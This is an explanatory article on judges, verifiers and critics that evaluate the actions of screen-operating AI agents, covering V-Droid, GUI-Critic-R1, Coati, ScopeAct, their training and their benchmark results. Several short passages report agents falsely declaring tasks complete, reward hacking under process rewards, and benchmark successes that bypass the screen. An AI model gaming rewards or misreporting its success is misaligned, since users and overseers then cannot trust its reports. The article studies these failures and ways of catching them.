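# Judging clicks and keystrokes before they run: verifiers and critics for agents that operate screens

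## How a program operates a screen, and where a judge can step in

A GUI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks through a graphical user interface, the windows, buttons and menus that software presents to people. It operates a phone, browser or desktop computer by tapping, clicking, swiping and typing. A user might ask it to add a calendar entry, rename a file or turn on Bluetooth, which it does on the same screens a person would use. Older automation tools did similar jobs with fixed scripts, which tended to break when a page layout changed. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, attributes the interest in GUI agents to the large amount of software, especially in finance, healthcare and industry, that other programs can access only through its screens.

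Mistakes these agents make on a live device have consequences. One remedy is to have a judge, which is a second model or sometimes an ordinary program, evaluate each action the agent proposes before the device carries it out. The judge's verdict can be used to pick the best of several proposals, send a bad one back, or reward the agent during training.

### The loop

Alibaba's agent of July 2026, which the MAI-UI Team (2026), in *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, describes, follows the usual pattern. At step t the model receives the user's instruction I, an observation oₜ (mainly a screenshot) and the history hₜ of what it has observed, reasoned and done so far. It returns some written reasoning rₜ and an action aₜ:

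(rₜ, aₜ) = π(I, oₜ, hₜ)

The device executes the action, the screen changes, and the new screen becomes the next observation. The policy π is the model inside the agent that proposes the next action. A step is one action together with the screen on which the policy chose it. An episode is the sequence of steps for one task, and it ends when the policy signals that the task is finished or reaches its step limit.

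Qwen-UI-Agent has a short list of actions. It can click, double-click, long-press, drag, type, open an app, press a system button such as back or home, and wait. It can also run a terminal command, call an outside service, or ask the user a question. Asking the user is intended for payments, sensitive data and other consequential operations.

Qwen-UI-Agent's policy can return several actions at once, which the device then executes in order without taking a new screenshot in between. On computer tasks, more than 40% of its outputs are such batches. This makes judging harder, because a judge that checks a batch before it runs has a real screenshot only for the first action, and the screens for the later actions do not exist yet.

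Besides the screenshot, many agents read the accessibility tree, a structured list of the elements on a screen and what a user can do with each, which the operating system provides for screen readers and similar aids. An entry can give a button's exact label, position and state, so the agent doesn't have to infer them from pixels. But the tree is sometimes missing or wrong. In *Coati*, Ying, Shi and colleagues (2026) present an agent that runs as an app on the phone itself and has to fall back on the screenshot for games, custom-drawn canvases and some embedded web pages. They also found that the agent's own floating panel could cause Android to mark nearly everything beneath it as invisible. In one case the tree kept only 2 of 63 elements, so a judge working from it would have had almost no information about the screen.

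The effect of a click depends partly on files, databases, the network and whatever the app holds in memory, which even a perfect tree and a sharp screenshot don't fully show. Hu and colleagues therefore treat the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard formalism in which an agent acts on observations that reveal only part of the true state. A judge that receives the same observations as the agent lacks the same information.

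### Before the action or after it

In an example from *Look Before You Leap* (Wanyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an agent to rename an audio recording to "my_audio". At the fifth step, the agent proposes pressing Delete, which could delete the recording and make the task fail. Before the action runs, a judge called GUI-Critic-R1 receives the screenshot and the proposed action. Its critique is that pressing Delete does not do what the user asked and could cause needless loss, and it recommends the Rename button instead.

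A judge that reviews an action before it runs has to predict what the action will do. This can be hard even for a button labelled Delete. In many apps, pressing it opens a confirmation dialog, so the first press is harmless and the dangerous action is confirming. Other apps delete the file immediately, and the screenshot before the press may look the same in both cases. Unlabelled icons and effects that depend on hidden state make prediction even harder.

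A judge that acts after execution has better evidence, because it can compare the old screen with the new one. Coati works this way on its slower and more careful route. The policy states what it expects to happen, the phone carries out the action, and a lighter model compares both screens with the expectation. It returns one of five verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|
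| Success | The expected change appeared | Continues |
| Failed | The action had no effect, or the expected state is absent | Plans again |
| Drifted | The agent has reached a state incompatible with the task | Recovers or stops |
| Unexpected | The screen changed, but differently from the prediction | Reasons from the new screen |
| Unknown | The evidence does not suffice | Looks again, without assuming success |

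Coati's faster route makes the comparison without an extra model call. The app itself checks for changed pixels near the element it pressed, changed text, or a flipped switch, and sends the evidence with the next request.

Checking a step by looking at its result doesn't help a user whose recording is already gone. This is Wanyan and colleagues' main objection to earlier agents that work this way, such as Mobile-Agent-v2. Reversing a mistake takes extra steps, and some actions, such as sending a message or permanently deleting something, are irreversible, meaning the agent cannot undo their effect from the interface.

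In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured how much recoverable errors reduce an agent's chance of completing a task. They took 312 recorded episodes in which an agent had made a first, recoverable error, restored the phone to its state just before and just after the error, and let a range of agents continue from each. Starting before the error rather than after it raised the share of completed tasks by 8.76 percentage points when the error fell within the first three steps, by 7.67 points for steps four to six, and by 3.41 points for later steps.

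Those gains are a fair but rough guide to how much a judge can help by blocking a recoverable mistake and letting the agent try again. The agent may repeat the error, and a judge that also names the right action could do better. The gains are smaller than one might expect because agents often recover on their own or fail later for some other reason. A judge that also blocks good actions could therefore quickly cancel the benefit, and much of the case for judging in advance has to rest on the errors that no agent can repair, which Lim and colleagues deliberately left out.

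Judging afterwards is useful for stopping an agent from reporting success it has not achieved. Ying and colleagues found that 8.0% of the tasks Coati declared complete were failures when it ran without its checks, compared with 5.4% when it ran with them. The checks did not increase the number of tasks completed. Coati completed 89.7% of tasks in the single trial without them and an average of 86.5% over three trials with them, a difference that Ying and colleagues attribute to variation between trials.

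A designer can choose different positions for different actions. On its faster route, before Coati taps a button with a label such as submit, send or pay, it asks a model whether the screen shows every value the task requires. In a test on a real phone, this check stopped an order for two copies when the user had asked for three. Such buttons are rare enough that the check adds only about one model call per task. But it runs only if Coati recognises the button as one that needs checking. Ying and colleagues do not list delete among the labels, so the check might never have run in the case of the audio recording.

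### A number or an explanation

Some judges, called verifiers, return only a score, which is used to rank actions. A verifier gives action a the score r(x, a), where x is the history and current screen. If a⁺ is a better action than a⁻, the verifier ranks the pair correctly when r(x, a⁺) > r(x, a⁻), which is how Lim and colleagues measure accuracy. Only the order of the scores matters for ranking, so a verifier whose scores are all too high can still choose well. V-Droid, an Android agent, uses a verifier to score every available action and takes the one with the highest score.

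A critic returns a verdict with a written explanation. GUI-Critic-R1 takes the current state and the proposed action and returns a correctness score between 0 and 1, a critique that gives the reasons, and a suggestion for a better action if the proposed one is wrong.

The renaming task shows the difference between a verifier and a critic. A good verifier scores Rename higher than Delete, and the agent presses Rename, provided that it is among the candidates. If the policy has proposed only Delete, ranking doesn't help. The agent could refuse any action that scores below some threshold, but then the absolute size of the score starts to matter, and the policy gets no information about which action to try instead. A critic can reject Delete and point to the right button. However, the agent has to wait for the critic's text at every step, and a confident explanation can make the policy abandon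 a correct action.

### Rewards

Judges also matter for training. In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a numerical reward and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. GUI agents usually receive an outcome reward, which depends only on the result of the episode: 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it did not. Hu and colleagues put typical episodes at 50 to 200 steps, so one reward covers many decisions. If the agent does delete the recording, the episode earns 0, and that 0 applies equally to the sensible steps that led to the right screen and to the press of Delete. This is known as the credit assignment problem.

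A process reward addresses this by giving each step its own reward. The early steps get some reward and Delete gets none, so training corrects the policy at the step where it went wrong. A program can often determine the result of an episode from the state of the device, but the merit of a single click is usually a matter of judgement. This is the weakness of process rewards, because a policy in training may discover actions that the judge rewards but that don't advance the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Hu and colleagues list it as an open problem even where a program can check the result.

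Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is one of two training methods that recur in this literature. It uses a second trained network to estimate how much better or worse an action turned out than the policy's average result in that situation, then raises or lowers the action's probability accordingly. It limits each update so that one batch of experience cannot move the policy far from the version that collected it.

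Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not use the second network. The policy produces a group of answers to the same prompt, and the method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, usually dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely, again in limited updates.

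### The test environments and their current scores

Researchers mostly evaluate agents by success rate, the share of a benchmark's tasks that the agent completes. In the five benchmarks that matter most for work on judges, the agent operates live software rather than working from a fixed set of screenshots.

- AndroidWorld, from Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2025), in *AndroidWorld*, has 116 tasks in 20 apps on an emulated Android phone, with fresh random details for each run.
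- AndroidLab has 138 tasks, also on Android.
- OSWorld has 369 desktop tasks that involve web apps, office software, files and combinations of these.
- WebArenaLitev2 is a smaller, revised selection from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites.
- WindowsAgentArena builds on OSWorld and has 154 tasks in 11 applications on Windows.

The AndroidWorld benchmark checks whether a task succeeded without relying on what the agent claims to have done. If the task is to send a text message, for example, a program searches the phone's message database for that text and recipient.

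When Rawles and colleagues published the benchmark, their best agent completed 30.6% of the tasks and people completed 80.0%. As of late 2026, the top entries on the public leaderboard have nearly perfect scores, but those scores need careful interpretation. Ying and colleagues ran several agents with the same underlying model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, under the official limits. Coati completed 86.5% of the tasks, Artemis came next with 77.6%, and two others completed about 59%, although Artemis and those two report about 90% in their own evaluations.

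Ying and colleagues trace the gap to two causes. The official rules allow about ten steps for a simple task, while the rival agents as released plan for up to 120. Some of the rivals' published successes also bypass the screen and write directly to an app's database. An agent limited to ten steps mostly can't recover from mistakes that an agent with 120 steps could repair, so the same judge may look valuable under the shorter limit and unnecessary under the longer one.

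Scores on OSWorld have risen just as fast. Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, reports that people scored 72.36% and the best model 12.24% in the original paper. According to XLANG's *OSWorld*, the project's page, the maintainers repaired faulty tasks in July 2025 and renamed the benchmark OSWorld-Verified. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists no single model from that month above 43.9%. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 was at 86.0% and the best complete agent system was at 90.2%.

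The maintainers have since released a much harder successor, OSWorld 2.0. Steel.dev's *osworld 2* describes it as 108 long tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours each, and warns against comparing scores between the two versions. The new benchmark measures both partial credit for reaching checkpoints and the share of tasks fully completed, and the two scores differ widely. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* reports that the leading model in its runs, Claude Opus 5, earned 77.67% in partial credit but completed only 44.33% of the tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model, earned 89.3% in partial credit on a subset of a later version, OSWorld 2.1.

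Much of the research on judges began with agents far weaker than the best ones of late 2026. In 2025, Wanyan and colleagues paired GUI-Critic-R1 with an agent that completed 22.4% of AndroidWorld tasks on its own and 27.6% with the critic's help. That agent left a judge many more mistakes to catch than the newer agents do on the same benchmark.

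## Scoring every available action and taking the best

GUI-Critic-R1 checks actions that a separate policy has proposed. V-Droid works without such a policy, scoring every available action and executing the best. *Advancing Mobile GUI Agents* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced this design, and a revised version of the paper appeared at the MobiCom conference in 2026. Because the judge makes nearly every decision, V-Droid is a useful test of how well an agent can perform by judging alone.

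### From the screen to a decision

Suppose V-Droid has to rename the audio recording from the earlier example. Each step goes as follows.

1. Fixed rules go through the accessibility tree and turn each interactive element into one or more candidate actions, such as tapping Rename or tapping Delete. A screen has about 20 interactive elements. The rules also add default actions, such as "navigate back".
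2. V-Droid inserts each candidate into a question that describes the task and the current situation and asks whether the action would help.
3. The verifier, a language model, answers Yes or No. V-Droid needs only the first token of the answer (a token is a word or part of a word) and derives a score from how strongly the model favours Yes.
4. The agent executes the candidate with the highest score. If that action involves typing, a language model writes the text.
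5. A language model updates the agent's memory, a written record of progress that helps with later steps.

Because of this order, the verifier approves typing into a field before the text exists. Even if it picks the right field, the language model can still enter the wrong name, recipient or amount, and the verifier can't reject the text before it is entered.

### Why scoring is fast

A language model first processes its whole prompt in parallel (prefilling), then generates its answer one token at a time, with another pass through the network for each token. An agent that writes out its reasoning before acting can need hundreds of these passes. Even short answers add substantial time. In *GUI-JEPA*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026) timed a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote actions of only about 12 tokens, and generating those tokens took at least half the time of each step.

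V-Droid's verifier stops after one token, so nearly all its work is prefilling. But it has to answer about 50 questions per step on average, since one element can allow several actions. Batching helps because a graphics processor can work on many questions at once.

The larger saving comes from processing the shared part of the prompt only once. The questions about one screen differ only in the candidate action, so the model can store the intermediate results for the shared part and reuse them for every candidate. Suppose the shared part has 5,000 tokens and each of 50 candidates adds 30. The model would process 251,500 tokens if it started every question from the beginning, but only 6,500 if it reused the shared part.

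Dai and colleagues measured 4.3 seconds for a complete step, including 0.44 seconds for scoring and 3.03 for updating the memory. Even with an instantaneous verifier, a step would take nearly four seconds. Most of the delay comes from generating text to update the memory, and the verifier was designed to avoid that kind of generation.

The first version of the paper reported 0.7 seconds per step and a lead of 9.5 percentage points over the best rival on AndroidWorld. The revised version reports 4.3 seconds and a lead of 5.2 points, but the project page, *V-Droid*, still showed the earlier figures in January 2026. The times differ because they measure different things. The survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (Bai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 0.7 seconds as the time per decision and 4.3 seconds as the time per step, and puts typical mobile agents above 20 seconds per step. V-Droid's success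 rate is the same in both versions, so its lead shrank because the revised comparison includes a stronger rival.

### Learning to rank

The verifier starts as Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Dai and colleagues trained it on pairs of actions from the same step, one right and one wrong, which people and the agent labelled together. If s⁺ is the score of the right action and s⁻ the score of the wrong one, the loss that training reduces is

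L = −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ maps the score difference to a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability the verifier assigns to the correct ranking. Suppose the verifier gives Rename 0.4 and Delete 0.6. The difference is −0.2, σ(−0.2) is about 0.45, and the loss is about 0.80. If training moves the scores to 0.9 for Rename and 0.1 for Delete, the difference is 0.8, σ(0.8) is about 0.69, and the loss falls to about 0.37. The loss is also steeper when the order is wrong, so training corrects misranked pairs more strongly than correctly ranked ones.

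The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so this training does not push the verifier to learn the absolute scores that a threshold for refusing actions would need. V-Droid executes the highest-scoring action even when every action on the list is bad.

Ordinary pairs come from screens on the correct route to the goal, so they don't cover what to do after a mistake. Dai and colleagues therefore added self-correcting pairs, in which the agent has already gone wrong and the right action repairs the error, often by navigating back. V-Droid completed 59.5% of AndroidWorld tasks with the self-correcting pairs and 52.2% without them.

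These pairs make up only about 2.5% of the training data. A verifier trained on many more of them could score going back too highly on screens where the agent should continue. With this small share, the verifier can learn when to recover from a mistake while most of its training still favors actions that make progress.

The 7.3-point gain corresponds to about eight tasks. V-Droid's results vary considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points across three sets of task details in a later test. The improvement is plausible and consistent with the purpose of the pairs, but its exact size is uncertain.

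### Published results and a later rerun

V-Droid completed 59.5% of tasks on AndroidWorld, 38.3% on AndroidLab and 49% on MobileAgentBench, another collection of Android tasks. Dai and colleagues reported that it beat earlier agents by 2.1 points on AndroidLab and 9 points on MobileAgentBench. These were strong results for an 8-billion-parameter verifier in 2025.

In *ScopeAct*, Zhang (2026) reran V-Droid's released verifier on AndroidWorld with three sets of task details, replacing the original large language model with GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model. V-Droid completed 52.0% of the tasks with up to 100 actions and 30 minutes per task, and 45.7% under the benchmark's official limits, which allow a median of 12 actions. Zhang corrected faults in the automatic checks for five kinds of task, but only in the runs with the longer limit.

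Both figures are below the published 59.5%. The difference may come partly from chance and partly from pairing the verifier with memory notes from a model it did not encounter in training. Under the longer limit, V-Droid completed 65.0% of the easy tasks but only 28.1% of the hard ones.

In Zhang's timings, V-Droid was faster per action than T3A, an agent that writes its actions with GPT-6.1 Sol, but slower per task. V-Droid took roughly 11 seconds per action and T3A took 13, but V-Droid needed 20.8 actions per task compared with 13.3 for T3A. As a result, V-Droid took 231 seconds per task and T3A took 177. Despite using a small verifier, V-Droid also called the large model 24.1 times per task. It still cost less, at $0.093 per task compared with $0.512 for T3A.

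### Is verifying easier than generating?

The case for V-Droid's design depends on a model being able to recognise a good action more easily than it can produce one. Some problems are like this, such as a sudoku, which takes much longer to solve than to check. It is less obvious that a tap on a screen is easier to check than to choose, because checking it means predicting what it will do, and the agent also needs that prediction to choose it.

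Dai and colleagues cite Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, who turned the idea into something measurable. A model f generates many answers to each question, and a verifier g scores them. Song and colleagues then keep or reweight the answers according to those scores, and define the generation-verification gap as the resulting improvement:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here J is the average quality of the answers, û_g is the verifier's score, and w converts scores into weights. If 50% of a model's answers are correct, but 60% of those the verifier keeps are, the gap is 10 percentage points. A gap of zero means the verifier's scores didn't help pick out better answers.

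Song and colleagues found that whether models could improve their answers by judging them depended on the model and the task. They sampled 128 answers to each of several thousand mathematics questions and had models judge their own work. Small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B had no positive gap with nearly all verification methods, even though they answered a fair share of the questions correctly. The gap was larger for more capable verifiers and smaller for more capable generators. Most models also failed to improve their own answers on information retrieval or on problems beyond their reasoning ability.

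When models judged answers by the probability of a single word, "Correct", the gap was sometimes zero or negative even for mid-sized models, including the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and 3.1. Judging was more reliable when the model wrote out its reasons before giving a score. V-Droid's one-token answer makes it faster but resembles the less reliable method.

V-Droid's own results with untrained verifiers agree with this. As the verifier, Llama-3.1-8B completed none of the AndroidWorld tasks before training, while GPT-4, a far larger model, completed 34.5% without training. Once trained, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the untrained GPT-4 by 25 points. Any natural advantage verification has therefore didn't help the small model until it was trained for this exact job.

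Completing a whole task also requires very accurate ranking. An agent that cannot recover from errors has to choose correctly about 95% of the time to complete 59.5% of ten-step tasks. At 80% per step, it would complete only about 11%. An agent can therefore fail most tasks even if its verifier is much better than chance on single screens.

In a comparison involving screens, Zhang had GPT-6.1 Sol choose from a list of ready-made actions at each step. T3A and another agent, M3A, used the same model but wrote their own actions. The results below also include two small models that write actions without help from a large one.

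| Agent | How it decides | Success, longer limit | Success, official limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Droid | Scores each listed action | 52.0% | 45.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol with a list | Chooses one listed action | 79.9% | 72.4% |
| T3A with GPT-6.1 Sol | Writes the action, from text only | 85.3% | 72.1% |
| M3A with GPT-6.1 Sol | Writes the action | 88.8% | 79.3% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | Writes the action | 56.0% | 54.6% |
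| MAI-UI-8B | Writes the action | 68.1% | 56.0% |

With a list of actions to choose from, GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well as T3A under the official limit and worse than both T3A and M3A under the longer one. The list should have helped if choosing an action were much easier than writing one. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the agents organise their work and records differently. T3A and M3A also refer to numbered elements when they write an action, so they partly choose from a list too. Choosing one item from a list in a single answer also differs from scoring every item separately, as V-Droid does.

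GUI-Owl-7B and MAI-UI-8B are about the size of V-Droid's verifier, and both matched or beat V-Droid in Zhang's test. A small agent therefore no longer needs V-Droid's design to reach V-Droid's success rate. However, the two models are newer and were trained differently, so their results do not show that writing actions is inherently better than scoring them.

Research outside screen operation is mostly more favorable to the claim that verification is easier than generation. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes this as the recurring finding in a large literature, but cites one exception, in which language models were better at writing test oracles (code that decides whether a program behaved correctly) than at telling which oracles were right. It also distinguishes judging a supplied item from listing all the acceptable items, which is itself a generation task. V-Droid sensibly uses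 fixed rules to list the available actions, but its verifier can then score only the actions those rules find.

This evidence suggests that verifying actions is easier than writing them for some models and some tasks, and that training can make a small model good at it. It does not show that screen agents generally do better by scoring actions than by writing them. The stronger arguments for V-Droid's design are its low cost and the speed of the scoring itself.

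### When the right action is not on the list

A verifier can choose only from the actions that the rules list. To see how often this limit might matter, Zhang examined 14,823 operations that seven agents had performed on AndroidWorld. A program could have built 82.6% of them directly from the accessibility tree and standard system actions. Another 11.1% involved entering or editing text. The remaining 6.3% were taps and drags at places with no corresponding element, such as tapping a point on a map or drawing a stroke on a canvas.

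The 6.3% figure overstates the loss, because 82% of those taps and drags happened in runs that failed anyway. In successful runs, they made up 2.0% of the operations. They are concentrated in a few tasks, so losing them is more like ruling out certain tasks than adding a small risk to every step. When Zhang removed such actions from his agent, ScopeAct, its success rate fell from 96.3% to 93.4%, and most of the tasks it lost involved drawings or maps.

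Wang and colleagues found a similar rate in AndroidControl, a collection of recorded phone tasks. Between 1.6% and 2.6% of the clicks in their tests landed where their rules had produced no candidate.

V-Droid's verifier is a text-only model, so an unlabelled icon gives it very little to judge. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured how common this is in about half of AndroidControl. Of the visible elements that need a written description because they show no text of their own, 57.27% had one. The share was 72.26% for buttons and 27.21% for input controls, which include text fields, checkboxes, switches and pickers. Counting the hint text in an empty field as a description raised the figure for input controls to 30.99%.

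These figures are lower bounds, because some of the undescribed images are decorative and don't need a name. Still, if the icons for Rename and Delete both lack descriptions, they can appear to the verifier as nearly identical entries that differ mainly in position, leaving it no good basis for ranking the two actions.

Benchmarks may understate this problem. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked at textless buttons and icons on the screens people visited in recorded tasks, and found that the ones people touched had descriptions 9.0 percentage points more often than the others. An agent tested on such recordings therefore works with targets that are better labelled than the rest of the screen.

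On other screens, such as the embedded web pages that Coati cannot read through the tree, the rules have almost nothing to work with. *Tactile* (2026), which describes an agent that operates computers mainly through accessibility data, also reports that some custom-built controls appear as one large container without usable parts, and that some listed actions do not reliably do anything. Some applications instead expose thousands of entries, many of them irrelevant or out of date. An agent then has to shorten the list before judging it, and may remove the entry it needs.

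### Successors in 2026

Several later agents also score a list of candidate actions but change other parts of the system. GUI-JEPA, by Wang and colleagues, makes the most radical change for speed by doing without a language model that generates text. One network turns the screenshot into numerical features, a second combines those features with each candidate, and small scoring models compare the results with the instruction. The system scores all the candidates in one pass and takes 51.5 to 74 milliseconds, compared with 207 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model that writes its action from the same inputs.

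GUI-JEPA's loss compares the right action with all the other candidates at once. It converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and penalises the system when the right action gets a low probability. With only two candidates, this is the same as V-Droid's pairwise loss. With fifty, the right action has to score higher than every other candidate, as it must when the agent is running.

GUI-JEPA is faster than the larger writing model but less accurate. Given the task's goal, it chose the recorded action on 61.0% of steps, compared with 70.9% for the larger model. When both also received an instruction for each step, their accuracy rose to 84.1% and 91.0%, respectively. GUI-JEPA has about 6% as many parameters, so the gap may reflect model size as well as the difference between scoring actions and writing them. Wang and colleagues tested only single recorded steps, with a correct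 history supplied each time, and GUI-JEPA has not yet been tested on whole tasks.

*GUI-JEPA* reports that a fast scorer's top choice was more likely to be wrong when its two highest scores were close together. An agent could therefore act on clear winners and send close calls to a larger model. The gap between the scores is only a moderately reliable guide. When a right choice was compared with a wrong one, the right choice had the wider gap about 74% of the time.

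Coati already divides the work this way. On its faster route, a light model selects from candidates that the app has built on the phone. By default, Coati passes a step to a larger model if the step involves typing or switching apps, or if the light model is exploring with a confidence of 0.6 or less. Ying and colleagues found that this arrangement cut the median time of everyday phone tasks by 39%, with comparable success. Coati's fallback to the screenshot also deals with one of V-Droid's main weaknesses. Another model turns the image into a list of elements with their positions and functions, and the light model can then choose from that list. The light model still can't choose an element that the other model misses.

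*Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) scores a handful of actions that an existing agent proposes, rather than listing candidates from the tree that describes the phone's screen. It can therefore choose the right action only if the agent proposes it, but it no longer depends on the tree to list that action.

ScopeAct provides the clearest evidence of what other components a selector needs. A large model, GPT-6.1 Sol, divides the task into subgoals and supplies any text to type. A small model, GPT-6 Luna, then chooses from the listed actions until the subgoal is complete. ScopeAct calls the large model again only when something goes wrong or the plan is finished. It completed 96.3% of AndroidWorld tasks under the longer limit and 81.0% under the official limit, with about five calls to the large model per task.

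Without the large model, Luna completed 16.7% of tasks. That figure exaggerates Luna's weakness at choosing actions, because removing the large model also removed the text Luna needed to type. But most of the other ablations point the same way. When Zhang kept the planner and removed only its final check of the finished task, success under the longer limit fell to 74.4%. Replacing Luna with Sol as the selector raised success by only half a point and multiplied the cost of selection by 22. Choosing the next tap was no longer the hard part once another model had broken the task into short, explicit pieces.

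*General Decision Models* (2026) reports a case without that support, in simulated customer service rather than on screens. A fast model called Jev took over choosing each action, while the original language model still wrote the details and replies. In the retail tasks, the median episode time fell from 257 to 147 seconds, but the success rate also fell, from 86.1% to 73.9%. The slowest episodes took longer than before, because the agent needed extra turns to deal with the consequences of bad choices.

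ScopeAct also lets the selector reject every listed action, which V-Droid's highest-score rule does not allow. If no action looks adequate, Luna can choose BREAK, which returns control to the large model. BREAK accounted for 296 of the 414 times the large model stepped in, and when Zhang made every such interruption end the task, success fell to 60.3%. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model close in size to V-Droid's verifier, used BREAK only 0.02 times per task, compared with 0.85 for Luna. With Qwen3.5-9B as the selector, ScopeAct averaged 18.6 actions instead of 12.7 on the tasks that both versions completed, and its success under the official limit fell from 81.0% to 57.8%.

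## Rejecting an action and explaining why

ScopeAct's selector can reject every action on its list, but it still needs a list. With a critic, the policy can propose any action it is able to write, including a tap on an unlabelled point of a map, and the critic approves it or sends it back with a reason. The critic judges one proposal at a time, rather than the fifty or so that V-Droid scores on each screen, so it is practical for it to write out its reasoning. However, a correction succeeds only if the critic identifies the fault and the policy turns the explanation into a better action.

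### What GUI-Critic-R1 writes

Wanyan and colleagues built GUI-Critic-R1 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba that reads images as well as text. The critic receives the user's instruction, the current screenshot, a written record of earlier actions and the proposed action. Its answer has five parts, always in the same order:

1. The observation describes the screen without considering the user's request.
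2. The possible result predicts what the action would do.
3. The critique assesses whether that result would help, given what the agent has already done.
4. The verdict is either "Correct" or "Incorrect".
5. The suggestion restates the action if it is correct and otherwise names one better action.

A language model writes from left to right, so this order lets the verdict draw on the predicted result.

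In one example, a user asks for a single video. The agent opens the camera, starts and stops a recording, and then proposes pressing the record button again. GUI-Critic-R1 describes the camera screen, predicts that the button will start a recording, and notes that a video already exists. It rejects the action and suggests ending the task. The critic needs the record of earlier actions to make this judgment, because pressing the same button was correct a few steps earlier.

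GUI-Critic-R1 can also reject actions that would work. When an agent tried to turn on Bluetooth through the Settings app, the critic recommended a shorter route, swiping down to the quick controls. Wanyan and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it stretches the meaning of "incorrect" and interrupts an agent that was on a workable route.

### Training the verdict and the suggestion

Training has two stages. In the supervised stage, the model learns to reproduce about 11,000 labelled examples, roughly 6,000 of which include written reasoning. This teaches it the layout and some basic knowledge of interfaces. The second stage uses GRPO, with the critic now in the role of the model that learns from rewards. For each example it writes six answers, and each answer receives the reward

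r = 0.1 × format + 0.8 × accuracy + 0.1 × suggestion

Each of the three terms is 0 or 1. The format term is 1 if the answer follows the required layout, and the accuracy term is 1 if the verdict matches the label. The suggestion term is 1 if another language model judges the suggested action to be similar to the one in the training data.

Take the proposal to press Delete when the user wants to rename a recording. The label is "Incorrect" and the recorded better action is pressing Rename. Three possible answers, all in the right layout, would earn these rewards:

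| Verdict | Suggestion | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Press Rename | 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Incorrect | Go back | 0.1 + 0.8 + 0 | 0.9 |
| Correct | Press Delete | 0.1 + 0 + 0 | 0.1 |

Suppose two of the six answers are "Incorrect, press Rename", one is "Incorrect, go back" and three are "Correct, press Delete". Their average reward is 0.53 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives about 1.07 for the Rename answers, 0.84 for the go-back answer and −1.00 for the Delete answers. Training therefore pushes the critic mainly towards rejecting Delete and only slightly towards suggesting Rename rather than going back.

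The suggestion has more influence on training once the critic reliably gets the verdict right. If all six answers reject Delete and three of them suggest Rename, those three get a reward of 1.0 and the others get 0.9. The average is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the answers that suggest Rename now get +1 and the others −1. The suggestion is worth only a tenth of the reward, but it provides the entire training signal on examples like this one.

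This may be why such a small weight has a visible effect. On 656 test examples with new instructions, adding the suggestion reward raised the share of suggestions that matched the recorded action from 47.7% to 52.4%, and the accuracy of the verdicts from 66.0% to 69.2%. Increasing the reward's weight from 0.1 to 0.8 improved the suggestions by only about one more point and made the verdicts about two points less accurate. A suggestion counts as wrong here if it differs from the recorded action, even if it would also have worked.

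Wanyan and colleagues' comparison does not clearly support their description of the supervised stage as crucial. On the same test, a critic trained with GRPO alone gave correct verdicts 69.05% of the time, compared with 69.20% for one trained in both stages. The supervised stage mostly improved the critic's suggestions, raising their score from 49.2% to 52.4%.

### Results on AndroidWorld

For the live test, Wanyan and colleagues added the critic to M3A, an agent that comes with AndroidWorld. If the critic approves an action, it runs. If the critic rejects it, the policy receives the critique with a note that its last decision may be incorrect, and it decides again. They tested this setup with two policies and several critics, including general-purpose models with no special training for the job.

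| Critic | When it judges | Success with Qwen2.5-VL-72B as policy | Success with GPT-4o as policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 22.4% | 23.9% |
| GPT-4o | After the action | 25.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o | Before the action | 22.4% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Before the action | 20.3% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Before the action | 23.2% | 25.9% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | Before the action | 27.6% | 29.4% |

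The increase from 22.4% to 27.6% amounts to six tasks. One such result could easily be luck, but the gain was about the same with the second policy. GUI-Critic-R1 helped both policies, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was before this training, made both worse.

GPT-4o was nearly useless as a critic before an action ran, though it was useful afterward. Wanyan and colleagues say this is because a critic working in advance has to predict how the interface will respond, and GPT-4o lacked the practical knowledge to do so. Some of its critiques and suggestions were wrong and misled the policy.

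That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is modest. Results from judging before and after the action differ by only about three tasks with each policy. The instructions also differed, since the critic judging afterwards had to suggest a remedy on the new screen rather than a replacement for the proposed action. *VisCritic* (2026), which describes a critic that compares screenshots, recommends judging after the action by default for a similar reason, which is that this avoids relying on a predicted screen. However, GUI-Critic-R1, which judges before the action, did better than GPT-4o judging afterwards by about three tasks with each policy, so specialised training may make up for not seeing the result.

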